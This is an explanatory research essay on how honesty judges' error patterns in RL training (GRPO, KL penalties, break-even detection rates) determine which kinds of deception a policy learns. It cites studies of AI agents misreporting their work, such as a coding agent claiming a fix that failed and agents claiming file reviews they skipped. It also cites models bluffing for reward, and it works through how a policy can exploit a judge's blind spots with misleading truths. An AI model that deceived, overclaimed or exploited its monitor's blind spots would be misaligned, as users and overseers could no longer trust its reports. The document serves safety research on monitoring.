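# Random and Systematic Errors in Honesty Judges, and Which Deceptions Training Selects

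## Honesty penalties and the two ways a judge can be wrong

An honesty penalty lowers a language model's training reward whenever a second model, the honesty judge, classifies an answer as deceptive. The judge may be another language model that reads the answer, or a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activations. Developers add the penalty to stop training from rewarding lies. Whether this works depends more on the pattern of the judge's mistakes than on their number. If the judge misses one lie in four at random, the penalty still lowers the average reward for every kind of lie. But if it always misses one kind, that kind earns as much reward as it did without the penalty, and training will tend to move the model toward it.

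### Honesty, accuracy and the incentive to deceive

Honesty means stating what one believes, while accuracy means believing what is true, so a model can have either without the other. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The MASK Benchmark* by first asking each model about a factual matter in a situation that made a falsehood useful. They then asked about the same matter several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy doesn't depend on them.

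Lying is also narrower than deception. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out lies of omission, and Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. An honesty judge may therefore face deception by fabrication, by omission, and by literally true but misleading statements.

A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and then reports back. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only after being challenged that its routine threw away every database command, because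 each one began with a comment. In the paper's sample of 435 work reports from real sessions, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents a simpler task, reviewing a folder of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Neither count shows that the agent "knew better" in Ren and colleagues' sense, since both teams compared reports with work records and did not infer intent. But as Yang and colleagues note, an evaluator that credits the claimed success without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work.

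*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) explains the incentive to bluff by comparing average rewards. A model must say whether a program has a bug. Tests can't confirm that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" always earns a reward of *b*, even when the program is broken. The answer "buggy" must include an input on which the program fails, and it earns *r* only if the program does fail on that input, which happens with probability *p*. On a broken program, falsely answering "correct" therefore earns more on average whenever *b* exceeds *pr*, whether or not the model has any wish to deceive. In six of the paper's seven experimental conditions, every run collapsed into bluffing once *pr* fell far enough below *b*, and no run collapsed with *pr* above *b*.

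Training may also make a model more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. Early in reinforcement learning, those beliefs made little difference to the model's honesty. Late in training, the model was much more likely to break promises or falsify a log if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks.

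### One training step

The model in training goes by the name of the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a step of a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating. An honesty penalty enters at the scoring stage:

1. The policy samples several answers to the same prompt.
2. Each answer receives a task reward. The honesty judge then reads the answers, and each one that it flags loses an amount λ, the honesty penalty.
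3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable.

Suppose the policy samples four reports on a failed repair (the numbers are invented). Two claim success and earn a task reward of 1 each. Two admit the failure and earn 0.4 each for partial work. The penalty λ is 1, and the judge catches one of the two false reports. The final rewards are 1, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.45. Only the lie that the judge missed is above average, so the training step makes that lie more probable and both honest reports slightly less probable. If the judge had caught both lies, the average would have been 0.2 and both honest reports would have been above it.

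The extra 0.6 that a false report earns before any penalty is the task gain, Δ. A larger λ can outweigh it if the judge catches enough false reports. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, use a penalty of this form, the observed reward minus λ times a score for verified deception. They prove that honesty earns more reward than deception if the verifier is perfect, some honest policy is among the best at the real task, and the expected penalty exceeds what deception gains from the evaluator's limited view. With a fallible judge, each kind of deception has its own break-even detection rate, below which it earns more reward than honesty.

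Many training runs also reduce the reward by β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of its starting model. A lower β lets the policy move further from its starting behaviour to increase its reward.

GRPO learns on-policy, from answers that the current policy has just written. If the judge misses a deceptive answer, the next round will contain more like it. Off-policy methods learn from a fixed set of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, uses pairs in which one answer is already marked as preferred. The policy writes nothing new during training, so it has less opportunity to discover wordings that the set lacks. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried both methods with labels based on the same values: 2 for a lie that the detector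 misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. As they acknowledge, an undetected lie still scores highest under this scheme. The methods differ in how easily the policy can learn to produce one.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two mistakes. A missed deception is a deceptive answer that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is an honest answer that it flags. Take 1,000 answers, 200 of them deceptive:

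| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 150 (caught) | 50 (missed deceptions) | 200 |
| Honest answers | 40 (false alarms) | 760 (rightly passed) | 800 |

The detection rate *d* is the share of deceptive answers that the judge flags, here 150/200 or 0.75. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of honest answers it flags, here 40/800 or 0.05. Their difference, *J* = *d* − *f* = 0.70, measures the judge's discriminating power and is known as Youden's index. *J* is more informative than accuracy. This judge classifies 910 of 1,000 answers correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 800 correctly and have a *J* of zero. For random errors, Rad and colleagues derive that *J* governs the direction and speed of learning.

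Two literatures use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. Researchers on lie detection, including Cundy and Gleave, treat deception as the positive class, so their false positive is an honest answer that the detector flags. Researchers on answer checkers treat a correct answer as the positive class, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. For an honesty judge, the equivalent mistake is missing a deception. A "low false-positive rate" can therefore mean either that the judge rarely flags honest answers or that it rarely misses deceptive ones. *J* is the same under both conventions, since it equals one minus the sum of the two error rates.

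More seriously, the table doesn't record *which* deceptions the judge missed. Suppose 160 of the 200 deceptive answers are fabrications and 40 are omissions. One judge might catch 120 fabrications and 30 omissions, three-quarters of each. Another might catch 150 fabrications and no omissions. Both produce exactly the table above, with the same *d*, *f* and *J*. But the second judge misses every omission, so a policy trained against it can keep omitting things without being penalized.

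### Random and systematic error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) precisely defines random and systematic errors for answer checkers, and the same definitions apply to honesty judges. A judge's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is deceptive, and systematic if it also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the topic, the length, a keyword, or the kind of deception. If the errors are random, the judge's false positive and false negative rates stay constant throughout training. If they are systematic, these rates can change even when the judge doesn't, because the policy may learn to write more or fewer of the answers that the judge gets wrong.

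Real detectors make systematic errors. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise some types of lie and tested them on others. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random truth, so guessing scores 0.5. On the types in the training data, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on unfamiliar types it stalled at about 0.70 to 0.75. Sandbagging, where a model feigns inability, was nearly impossible to catch with detectors trained on other lies. The researchers think the detectors had learned the surface form of each type. Not every judge need be so narrow, since one much larger model reached 0.98 to 0.99 in the same study with only a prompt.

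In practice people call a judge's errors "random" in at least three situations, and only some of what they describe meets the definition.

**Judges sometimes change their verdict when asked again.** Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same pairs of answers twice, at the temperature setting that should make its output most repeatable. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. This instability is strictly random error only if it affects all honest answers equally and all deceptive answers equally, which may well not be the case. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for software, the repeatability of one judge's verdicts was in the low 90s per cent for code repairs but only in the 70s for generated tests.

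**The verdict is wrong in the same way each time a question comes up.** A judge with a false belief about some fact will flag every honest answer that contradicts that belief. Sampling more answers to the question would average out random errors, but not this one. The nearest evidence comes from training on wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the data was wrong and by 9.8% when all of it was, and that random annotations left the model well below its starting point. Even if the mislabeled questions were chosen at random, the error is systematic for the policy because it recurs whenever the same question comes up.

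**The verdict looks arbitrary but follows a feature of the answer.** Egashira and colleagues planted such a fault in an arithmetic checker, which accepted any output that contained a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. A person who skimmed a few of the wrongly accepted answers might see no connection between them. Repeating the checks would not expose the fault either, because the checker gives the same verdict every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats a judge's instability and its systematic bias as separate layers of reliability. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on repeated tests, with a test-retest score of 0.992, but it was also among the most prone to favour an answer because of its position.

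This position bias is systematic, but a policy can't exploit it unless it controls where its answer appears. The features that matter for training are those the policy can learn to produce or avoid. When Egashira and colleagues planted a systematic error that the model could hardly exploit, training was slower but otherwise resembled training under random noise. The policy must also already show the behaviour at least occasionally, because in Rad and colleagues' model training can only amplify answers that already have some probability. If a judge raises false alarms on honest answers that admit uncertainty, the policy can instead escape the penalty by no longer admitting it. Features of the question also matter, because the policy reads its questions even though it doesn't choose them. If a judge is weak on medical questions, the policy can learn to deceive on those and be honest everywhere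 else.

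## Estimating how much random error weakens the penalty

If a judge's errors are random, its detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* are enough to work out what they do to the honesty penalty. A deceptive answer loses λ with probability *d*, so it loses λ*d* on average. An honest answer loses λ*f* on average. GRPO only compares answers with one another, so what matters is the difference between the two losses:

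λ*d* − λ*f* = λ(*d* − *f*) = λ*J*

If a judge has *d* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.05, then *J* is 0.75. With λ set to 1, the average penalty is 0.75 higher for a lie than for the truth. With a perfect judge, the difference would be 1. Dividing λ by *J*, which raises it to about 1.33, restores the difference to 1.

### When random error makes lying pay

The gap also has to exceed the task gain Δ, which was 0.6 in the earlier example of the failed repair. With a perfect judge and λ = 1, honesty is ahead by 0.4. With the judge above, it is ahead by only 0.15. The judge's errors reduce the penalty by a quarter, which reduces the advantage of being honest by more than half.

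A weaker judge can leave lying with a higher expected reward than honesty. With *d* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.35, *J* is 0.30, and lying comes out ahead by 0.30 even though the judge flags lies nearly twice as often as truths. The break-even detection rate is *f* + Δ/λ, so at this false-alarm rate the judge would have to catch 95% of lies to cancel the advantage of lying.

So lying can earn more reward than honesty even when the judge has no blind spot, simply because λ*J* is less than Δ. Raising λ above Δ/*J*, which is 2 for the weaker judge, fixes this. But Δ varies from prompt to prompt, so a λ that is large enough on average may still be too small where a lie gains an unusually large reward.

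### The cost in samples

Raising λ restores the average gap, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor. Suppose we estimate the gap from *n* deceptive and *n* honest answers, by comparing how often the judge flags each. With λ = 1, the variance of that estimate is [*d*(1 − *d*) + *f*(1 − *f*)]/*n*. Dividing by *J*² expresses it relative to the size of the gap:

- For the judge with rates (0.80, 0.05), this is (0.16 + 0.0475)/0.5625, or about 0.37/*n*.
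- For the judge with rates (0.65, 0.35), it is (0.2275 + 0.2275)/0.09, or about 5.1/*n*.

The weaker judge therefore needs about 14 times as many samples for the same relative precision. Changing λ does not affect this ratio, because λ² appears in both the variance and the squared gap and cancels.

GRPO makes this comparison implicitly in every group. In a group of four lies and four truths, the weaker judge flags more truths than lies about 11% of the time, and equal numbers another 19% of the time. The stronger judge flags more truths than lies less than 0.1% of the time. A long training run can average over many groups, so training with a weak judge can still instill honesty if λ is large enough, but slowly. Developers can also correct the gradient for known error rates, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025)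 does.

### How the share of bad answers changes

Rad and colleagues model the whole course of training to find out whether noise only slows learning or also changes where it ends. In their model the verdict is the entire reward: 1 if the checker passes an answer and 0 if it does not. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer to some prompt. For an honesty judge, "bad" would mean deceptive. The derivation has four steps:

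1. A good answer passes with probability 1 − *f* and a bad one with probability 1 − *d*, so their average rewards differ by *J*.
2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(*p*). The difference becomes *J*/σ(*p*).
3. The update shifts the log-odds of a bad answer by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times this difference. If nearly all answers are of one type, there is little to compare.
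4. Converting log-odds back to a probability multiplies by *p*(1 − *p*) again, because a given shift in log-odds moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near a half.

Putting these together gives

d*p*/d*t* = −η *J* *p*²(1 − *p*)² / σ(*p*)

where η is the learning rate. The variance σ(*p*)² equals *q*(1 − *q*), and *q* = 1 − *f* − *Jp* is the share of all answers that pass.

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction of change. The share of bad answers falls towards zero if *J* is positive, grows until they dominate if *J* is negative, and stays the same on average if *J* is zero. The size of *J* affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that halving it roughly doubles the number of steps.

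The paper also splits the bad answers into several types. Random errors favour no type, so the most common type shrinks fastest relative to the others, and the remaining bad answers spread out evenly across the types. A judge that detected some kinds of deception more often than others would break this pattern, because each kind would have its own *J*.

The model must change for an honesty penalty because lies earn Δ in task reward. The difference in step 1 becomes λ*J* − Δ instead of *J*, and σ becomes the standard deviation of the combined reward. The turning point moves from *J* = 0 to *J* = Δ/λ. A judge with *J* = 0.30 would improve the policy in the original model, but in the repair example, with λ = 1, it would train the policy to lie.

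### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, and randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps, with groups of eight answers and a KL coefficient of zero. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

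| *J* | Wrong programs passed (missed errors) | Correct programs rejected (false alarms) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. For positive *J*, the gain over the starting model was very roughly proportional to *J*: 8.0 points at 1.0, 5.8 at 0.7, and 3.2 or 1.8 at 0.3. We'd expect this if noise slows learning and every run stops at the same step. These results don't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

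The last row fits less well. A *J* of −0.1 should make the policy worse only slowly, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time that a *J* of 0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, making the true *J* lower than planned. Whatever the cause, a judge with a *J* near the turning point is riskier than the equation implies.

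### Why missed errors cost more at the same *J*

Of the two settings with *J* = 0.3, the one with only false alarms does 1.4 points better. Rad and colleagues link this to their result about the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, since the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/*t*² when there are no false alarms and only as 1/*t* when there are some.

The factor σ(*p*) gives a better explanation. About 87% of the model's programs were wrong at the start. A checker that rejects every wrong program and 70% of the correct ones passes only about 4% of programs, so σ is about 0.19, and dividing by it greatly magnifies the effect of each pass. A checker that passes every correct program and 70% of the wrong ones passes about 74%, so σ is about 0.44. According to the equation, learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker. The real advantage was probably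 smaller, because the equation describes very large groups and many groups of eight would have contained no pass.

This ordering reverses when fewer than half of the answers are bad. If 20% are deceptive, σ is about 0.43 with only false alarms and 0.24 with only missed deceptions, so the missed deceptions now slow learning less. Many policies are honest most of the time when training starts. For them, the advice that missed errors are the more dangerous kind does not follow from these experiments, at least while the errors are random. (Variation in the task reward also adds to σ, which would shrink the difference in either direction.)

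### Larger doses of noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped rewards in mathematics training. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, which leaves a *J* of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where *J* is zero, it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. A positive *J* evidently does not guarantee success for every model.

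Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked at how the errors cluster. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured progress with clean tests on 90 others. During training they flipped test results at random, drawing new flips each time a problem came up. In the main experiment, a flip reversed every test result for the whole group of 16 answers. Late in training, the average score was within one percentage point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. The best score in each run fell by 8.3 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

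Reversing 10% of individual answers or individual test results lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models, though each setting had only one or two runs. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it by about one point or less.

Flipping a whole group reverses every comparison in it but keeps their relative sizes, so the average update is the clean update multiplied by *J*, which is 1 − 2 × the flip rate. Flipping answers separately also changes their order within the group and changes σ. If a tenth of the answers are bad and the flip rate is 10%, learning runs at 80% of its clean speed when whole groups are flipped, but at about 62% when answers are flipped separately, according to Rad and colleagues' equation. Using *J* alone therefore underestimates the slowdown from separate flips.

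An honesty judge usually reads one answer at a time, so separate flips seem closer to how it errs, though real errors may fall between the two. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, although differences in question difficulty may explain some of that correlation.

### What carries over to honesty

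The formula λ*J* and the sample calculation still apply here, since they require only random errors and a judge that either flags an answer or doesn't, but the tolerance figures don't, because in these experiments wrong answers earned reward only through the checker's mistakes. At a 20% flip rate *J* is 0.6, which barely hurt Plesner and colleagues' model when whole groups flipped. In the repair example with λ = 1, the same *J* gives a penalty of 0.6, which would exactly cancel the task gain of 0.6 and leave the policy with no incentive to be honest. At 40% flips, lying would earn 0.4 more than honesty, so a developer who wants to rely on those figures has to raise λ first.

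Plesner and colleagues also never flipped one part of the reward, a 0.25 penalty for failing to present code in the required format. Even at 50% flips, the model's average best score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. An honesty judge may not provide any signal as dependable as the format penalty.

The largest assumption is that errors are random and stay that way. In all three studies, the researchers set the error rates themselves. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that a real checker's error rates may drift as the policy changes, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled flips do not represent persistent blind spots. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models acting as judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with clean tests. With the smaller judge, the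 reward kept rising while the true score declined. They ran each judge only once and could not identify the cause, but random error alone would not normally produce that pattern.

A policy can also improve when the verdicts contain no information. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a probability, amplifies answers that the model already favoured. Another is that the model had memorised parts of the benchmark. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient, because they also found gains in other model families and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach anything by itself. Rising honesty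 scores therefore do not prove that the judge works. A developer could measure how much of the rise is due to the judge by comparing it with the rise in a run that uses random verdicts.

### Fixed budgets and KL terms

"Rate, not fate" describes training that runs indefinitely with no KL term. Real runs end, and a policy that learns more slowly will still be telling more lies when they do. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. Independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. The setup also left out clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test, so noise did not cause the entire loss.

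With a KL term, more training may not close the gap. Rad and colleagues show that the share of bad answers then settles between zero and its value in the reference model, at the point where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards that model. A lower *J* weakens the push, so more bad answers remain.

The effect can be large. Under the simpler objective of maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of lying by e^(−(λ*J* − Δ)/β). If 20% of answers are lies at the start, β is 0.1, λ is 1 and Δ is 0.6, a perfect judge reduces lies to about 0.5% of answers. The judge with *J* = 0.75 leaves about 5%, however long training continues. Dividing λ by *J* would bring this back to about 0.5%, so under this objective raising the penalty lowers the final rate of lying as well as speeding up training.

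### Graded scores with extreme errors

All of this assumes that the judge either flags an answer or doesn't, so one mistake can change the reward by at most λ. Some judges instead give a graded score, and the developer may subtract more for a more suspicious answer. A graded score can be wrong by a much larger amount, so the frequency of very large errors matters.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward equal to an answer's true value plus an error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. These policies give slightly more probability to answers with enormous errors in their favour, which barely changes the KL divergence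 but greatly raises the average reward.

In this argument, the judge's error can be statistically independent of an answer's true value and still recur every time the judge scores that answer. Such an error is systematic in the sense used here, and a policy can learn to give answers that benefit from it. An audit that checked only whether errors were related to honesty would miss it.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ. A developer using a graded honesty score can rule out heavy-tailed error by capping the score or converting it to a yes-or-no flag, since either change gives the error a fixed maximum.

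## Predicting which deceptions a judge's blind spots will favour

A judge with blind spots detects some kinds of deception more often than others, so training can remove one kind while making another more common. For a policy trained with a KL term, a short formula predicts the mix of deceptions that remains.

Take a single prompt and sort the possible answers into honest ones and several kinds of deception. Kind i starts with a share π₀(i) of the policy's answers, and it has a task gain Δᵢ and a detection rate dᵢ. As before, f is the false-alarm rate, λ the honesty penalty and β the KL coefficient. If training reaches the best policy for its objective, the final shares π∗ satisfy

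π∗(i) / π∗(honest) = [π₀(i) / π₀(honest)] × exp[(Δᵢ − λ(dᵢ − f)) / β]

The expression Δᵢ − λ(dᵢ − f) is the kind's net gain: how much more reward it earns than honesty, on average, once the judge has done its work. Dividing by β and exponentiating makes small differences matter a great deal. With β = 0.1, every extra 0.1 of net gain multiplies the odds of that deception by about 2.7. (If every kind has the same task gain and detection rate, dᵢ − f is just *J*, and the formula reduces to the one for random errors.)

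### Where the formula comes from

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Four steps lead from there to the formula:

1. Adding a little probability to an answer y changes the objective, per unit added, by r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1], where r(y) is the answer's average reward.
2. At the best policy this quantity is the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from one answer to another would raise the objective.
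3. Setting it equal for a deceptive and an honest answer, and rearranging, shows that the log-odds between them shift by their difference in reward divided by β.
4. Relative to the task reward for honesty, a deception of kind i earns Δᵢ − λdᵢ on average and an honest answer earns −λf. The difference is Δᵢ − λ(dᵢ − f).

*EXACT* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy scores as high on the objective.

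Real algorithms only approximate this. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that GRPO and its relatives optimise surrogate objectives. One discrepancy is easy to correct for. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which has the same effect on the optimum as replacing β with βσ. Since σ is below 1 for rewards on the scale used here, a GRPO run would move further from its starting model than expected from its nominal β.

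### The break-even detection rate

Setting a kind's net gain to zero gives its break-even detection rate, below which it gains on honesty:

dᵢ = f + Δᵢ/λ

With f = 0.05, Δᵢ = 0.3 and λ = 1, the judge has to catch 35% of a given kind of deception to stop training from favouring it over honesty. Raising the penalty λ to 2 lowers the required catch rate to 20%, and a penalty of 6 lowers it to 10%. No finite penalty lowers it to 5%, because Δᵢ/λ never reaches zero.

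If the judge flags a kind of deception no more often than it flags honest answers (dᵢ ≤ f), no value of λ will suppress that deception as long as it brings some task gain. At dᵢ = f, the penalty cancels out of the comparison and the deception keeps its full task gain. Below f, the judge penalises honest answers more often than the deception, so raising λ increases the deception's advantage.

Detection rates alone don't identify which kinds of deception are most likely to grow, because growth depends on Δᵢ − λdᵢ. A kind that the judge catches 60% of the time will still grow relative to honesty if its task gain is 0.7, because its break-even detection rate is then 75%.

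Two experimental results fit the idea of a threshold. Cundy and Gleave found that the policy's tendency to lie rose sharply as the detector caught a smaller share of lies. If their policy had received their label values of 2, 1 and −1 directly as rewards, Δ would have been 1 and λ 3, so the break-even detection rate with no false alarms would have been one third. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model did not exploit a planted fault that accepted wrong answers only half the time. Such a wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.5 and a right one earns 1, so the formula also predicts that training should favour right answers.

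### Two judges with the same overall detection rate

The numbers in this example are invented. At the start, 70% of a policy's answers are honest, 20% are fabrications, 8% are omissions and 2% are literally true but misleading. Every deception has a task gain of 0.3, and λ = 1, β = 0.1 and f = 0.05.

Judge R detects 80% of every kind of deception. Judge S detects 95% of fabrications, 60% of omissions and 10% of misleading truths. At the starting shares, S catches 0.19 + 0.048 + 0.002 = 0.24 of the 0.30, which is also 80%. Both judges have a *J* of 0.75 on a test set drawn from the starting policy.

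Under R, every deception has a net gain of 0.3 − (0.80 − 0.05) = −0.45. The odds of each kind shrink by a factor of e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and total deception falls to 0.3 × 0.011/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.011), about 0.5%. Under S the kinds separate:

| | Starting share | S detects | Net gain | Factor | Share × factor | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | (5% false alarms) | 0 | 1 | 0.7000 | 73.6% |
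| Fabrication | 0.20 | 95% | −0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Omission | 0.08 | 60% | −0.25 | 0.082 | 0.0066 | 0.7% |
| Misleading truth | 0.02 | 10% | +0.25 | 12.2 | 0.2436 | 25.6% |

Training ends with 26% deception, 97% of it misleading truths. Judge S has not changed, but its overall detection rate has fallen from 80% to 11%, and its *J* from 0.75 to 0.06, because the policy's deceptions are now almost all of the kind that S misses.

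The two runs would look about equally successful to a developer who only counted flags, although one policy deceives more than fifty times as often as the other. Each judge flags 27.5% of answers at the start. By the end, R flags 5.4% and S flags 6.7%, and most of each judge's flags at that point are false alarms.

Compared with using no judge, judge S cuts total deception by more than two thirds but quadruples misleading truths. Without a penalty, every deception has a net gain of 0.3, and its odds grow by a factor of e³, about 20. Deception then reaches 90%, made up of 60% fabrications, 24% omissions and 6% misleading truths. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a similar risk in preference training, where a policy that learns from a cheap labeler that usually prefers deceptive answers can end up with more undetected deception.

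S reduces the number of misleading truths per honest answer from 0.57 without a judge to 0.35. Their share still rises because S eliminates fabrications and omissions. A judge can therefore make one kind of deception more common just by suppressing other kinds.

Whether that trade is good depends on how harmful each kind of deception is. By these numbers, S does more harm than training without a judge only if one misleading truth is worse than about four other deceptions. But if a misleading truth is more than about 15% more harmful than the average fabrication or omission, the developer would have had a less harmful model by keeping the starting model and not running this training. Misleading truths may well be harder for users to notice, which could make them more harmful.

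### Changing the penalty and the KL coefficient

The table gives total deception at the end of training when one setting changes and the others stay as above.

| | Judge R | Judge S |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.1 (the example) | 0.5% | 26% |
| λ = 2 | 0.0003% | 17% |
| β = 0.2 | 4.3% | 13% |
| β = 0.05 | 0.005% | 81% |

Doubling λ almost eliminates deception under R but only reduces it to 17% under S, because a detection rate of 10% is still below the new break-even rate of 20%. At λ = 6, misleading truths break even with honesty, and total deception is about 3%. A false alarm then lowers an honest answer's reward by 6, twenty times the task gain, which adds to the pressure to avoid honest answers that the judge tends to flag.

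Now suppose that S detected only 3% of misleading truths, slightly below its false-alarm rate. Total deception would be 42% at λ = 1 and 81% at λ = 10. Raising the penalty, the natural response to a policy that still deceives, would nearly double the rate of deception.

β works in opposite directions for the two judges. A smaller β helps if honesty earns the most reward and hurts if a blind spot does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the limiting case: as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the starting model can produce. Those are honest answers under R and misleading truths under S. A developer who doubts the judge therefore has a reason to keep β high, at the price of removing less of the deception that the judge does catch.

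Task gains matter as much as detection rates. If omissions gained 0.7 instead of 0.3, they would end at 28% of answers under S, compared with 19% for misleading truths, even though the judge detects omissions six times as often.

### Errors that the reward cannot see

A related theory, from *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026), concerns software that translates questions into database queries. The paper observes that developers usually reward a query for returning the same output as a reference query. If asked how many female students are enrolled, the software might include an unnecessary table of courses and still return the right count. The query is slower and more fragile, but it gets full reward.

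They define a reward's sensitivity to an error type as the absolute difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it:

RES = | E[R | error] − E[R | no error] |

The Reward Blindness theorem covers the case where this sensitivity is zero. If training subtracts the average reward as a baseline, queries with and without the error both have an average advantage of zero, so the expected update contains nothing that systematically makes the error more or less common. The error rate can still drift through sampling noise, or because the error tends to occur with something that affects the reward. A second result is that, for small learning rates, the error rate falls in proportion to this sensitivity.

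The team checked this with simulations of GRPO in which the policy started with a 30% chance of a wrong filter condition and a 20% chance of a wrong way of combining tables. These two probabilities were the whole policy. Filter errors changed the output 90% of the time. When table errors never changed the output, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 steps, while the filter-error rate had fallen to 0.4%. When 30% of table errors changed the output, the table-error rate fell to 5.4% by step 500. Adding a penalty from perfect error detectors lowered it to 2.1% by the same step.

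They also tried detectors that missed 10% of errors and raised false alarms on 20% of clean queries. Before training, perfect detectors gave error-free queries an advantage of 0.79 over queries with an invisible table error, and these noisy ones gave 0.53. The ratio is 0.67, close to the *J* of 0.70 that random errors would imply.

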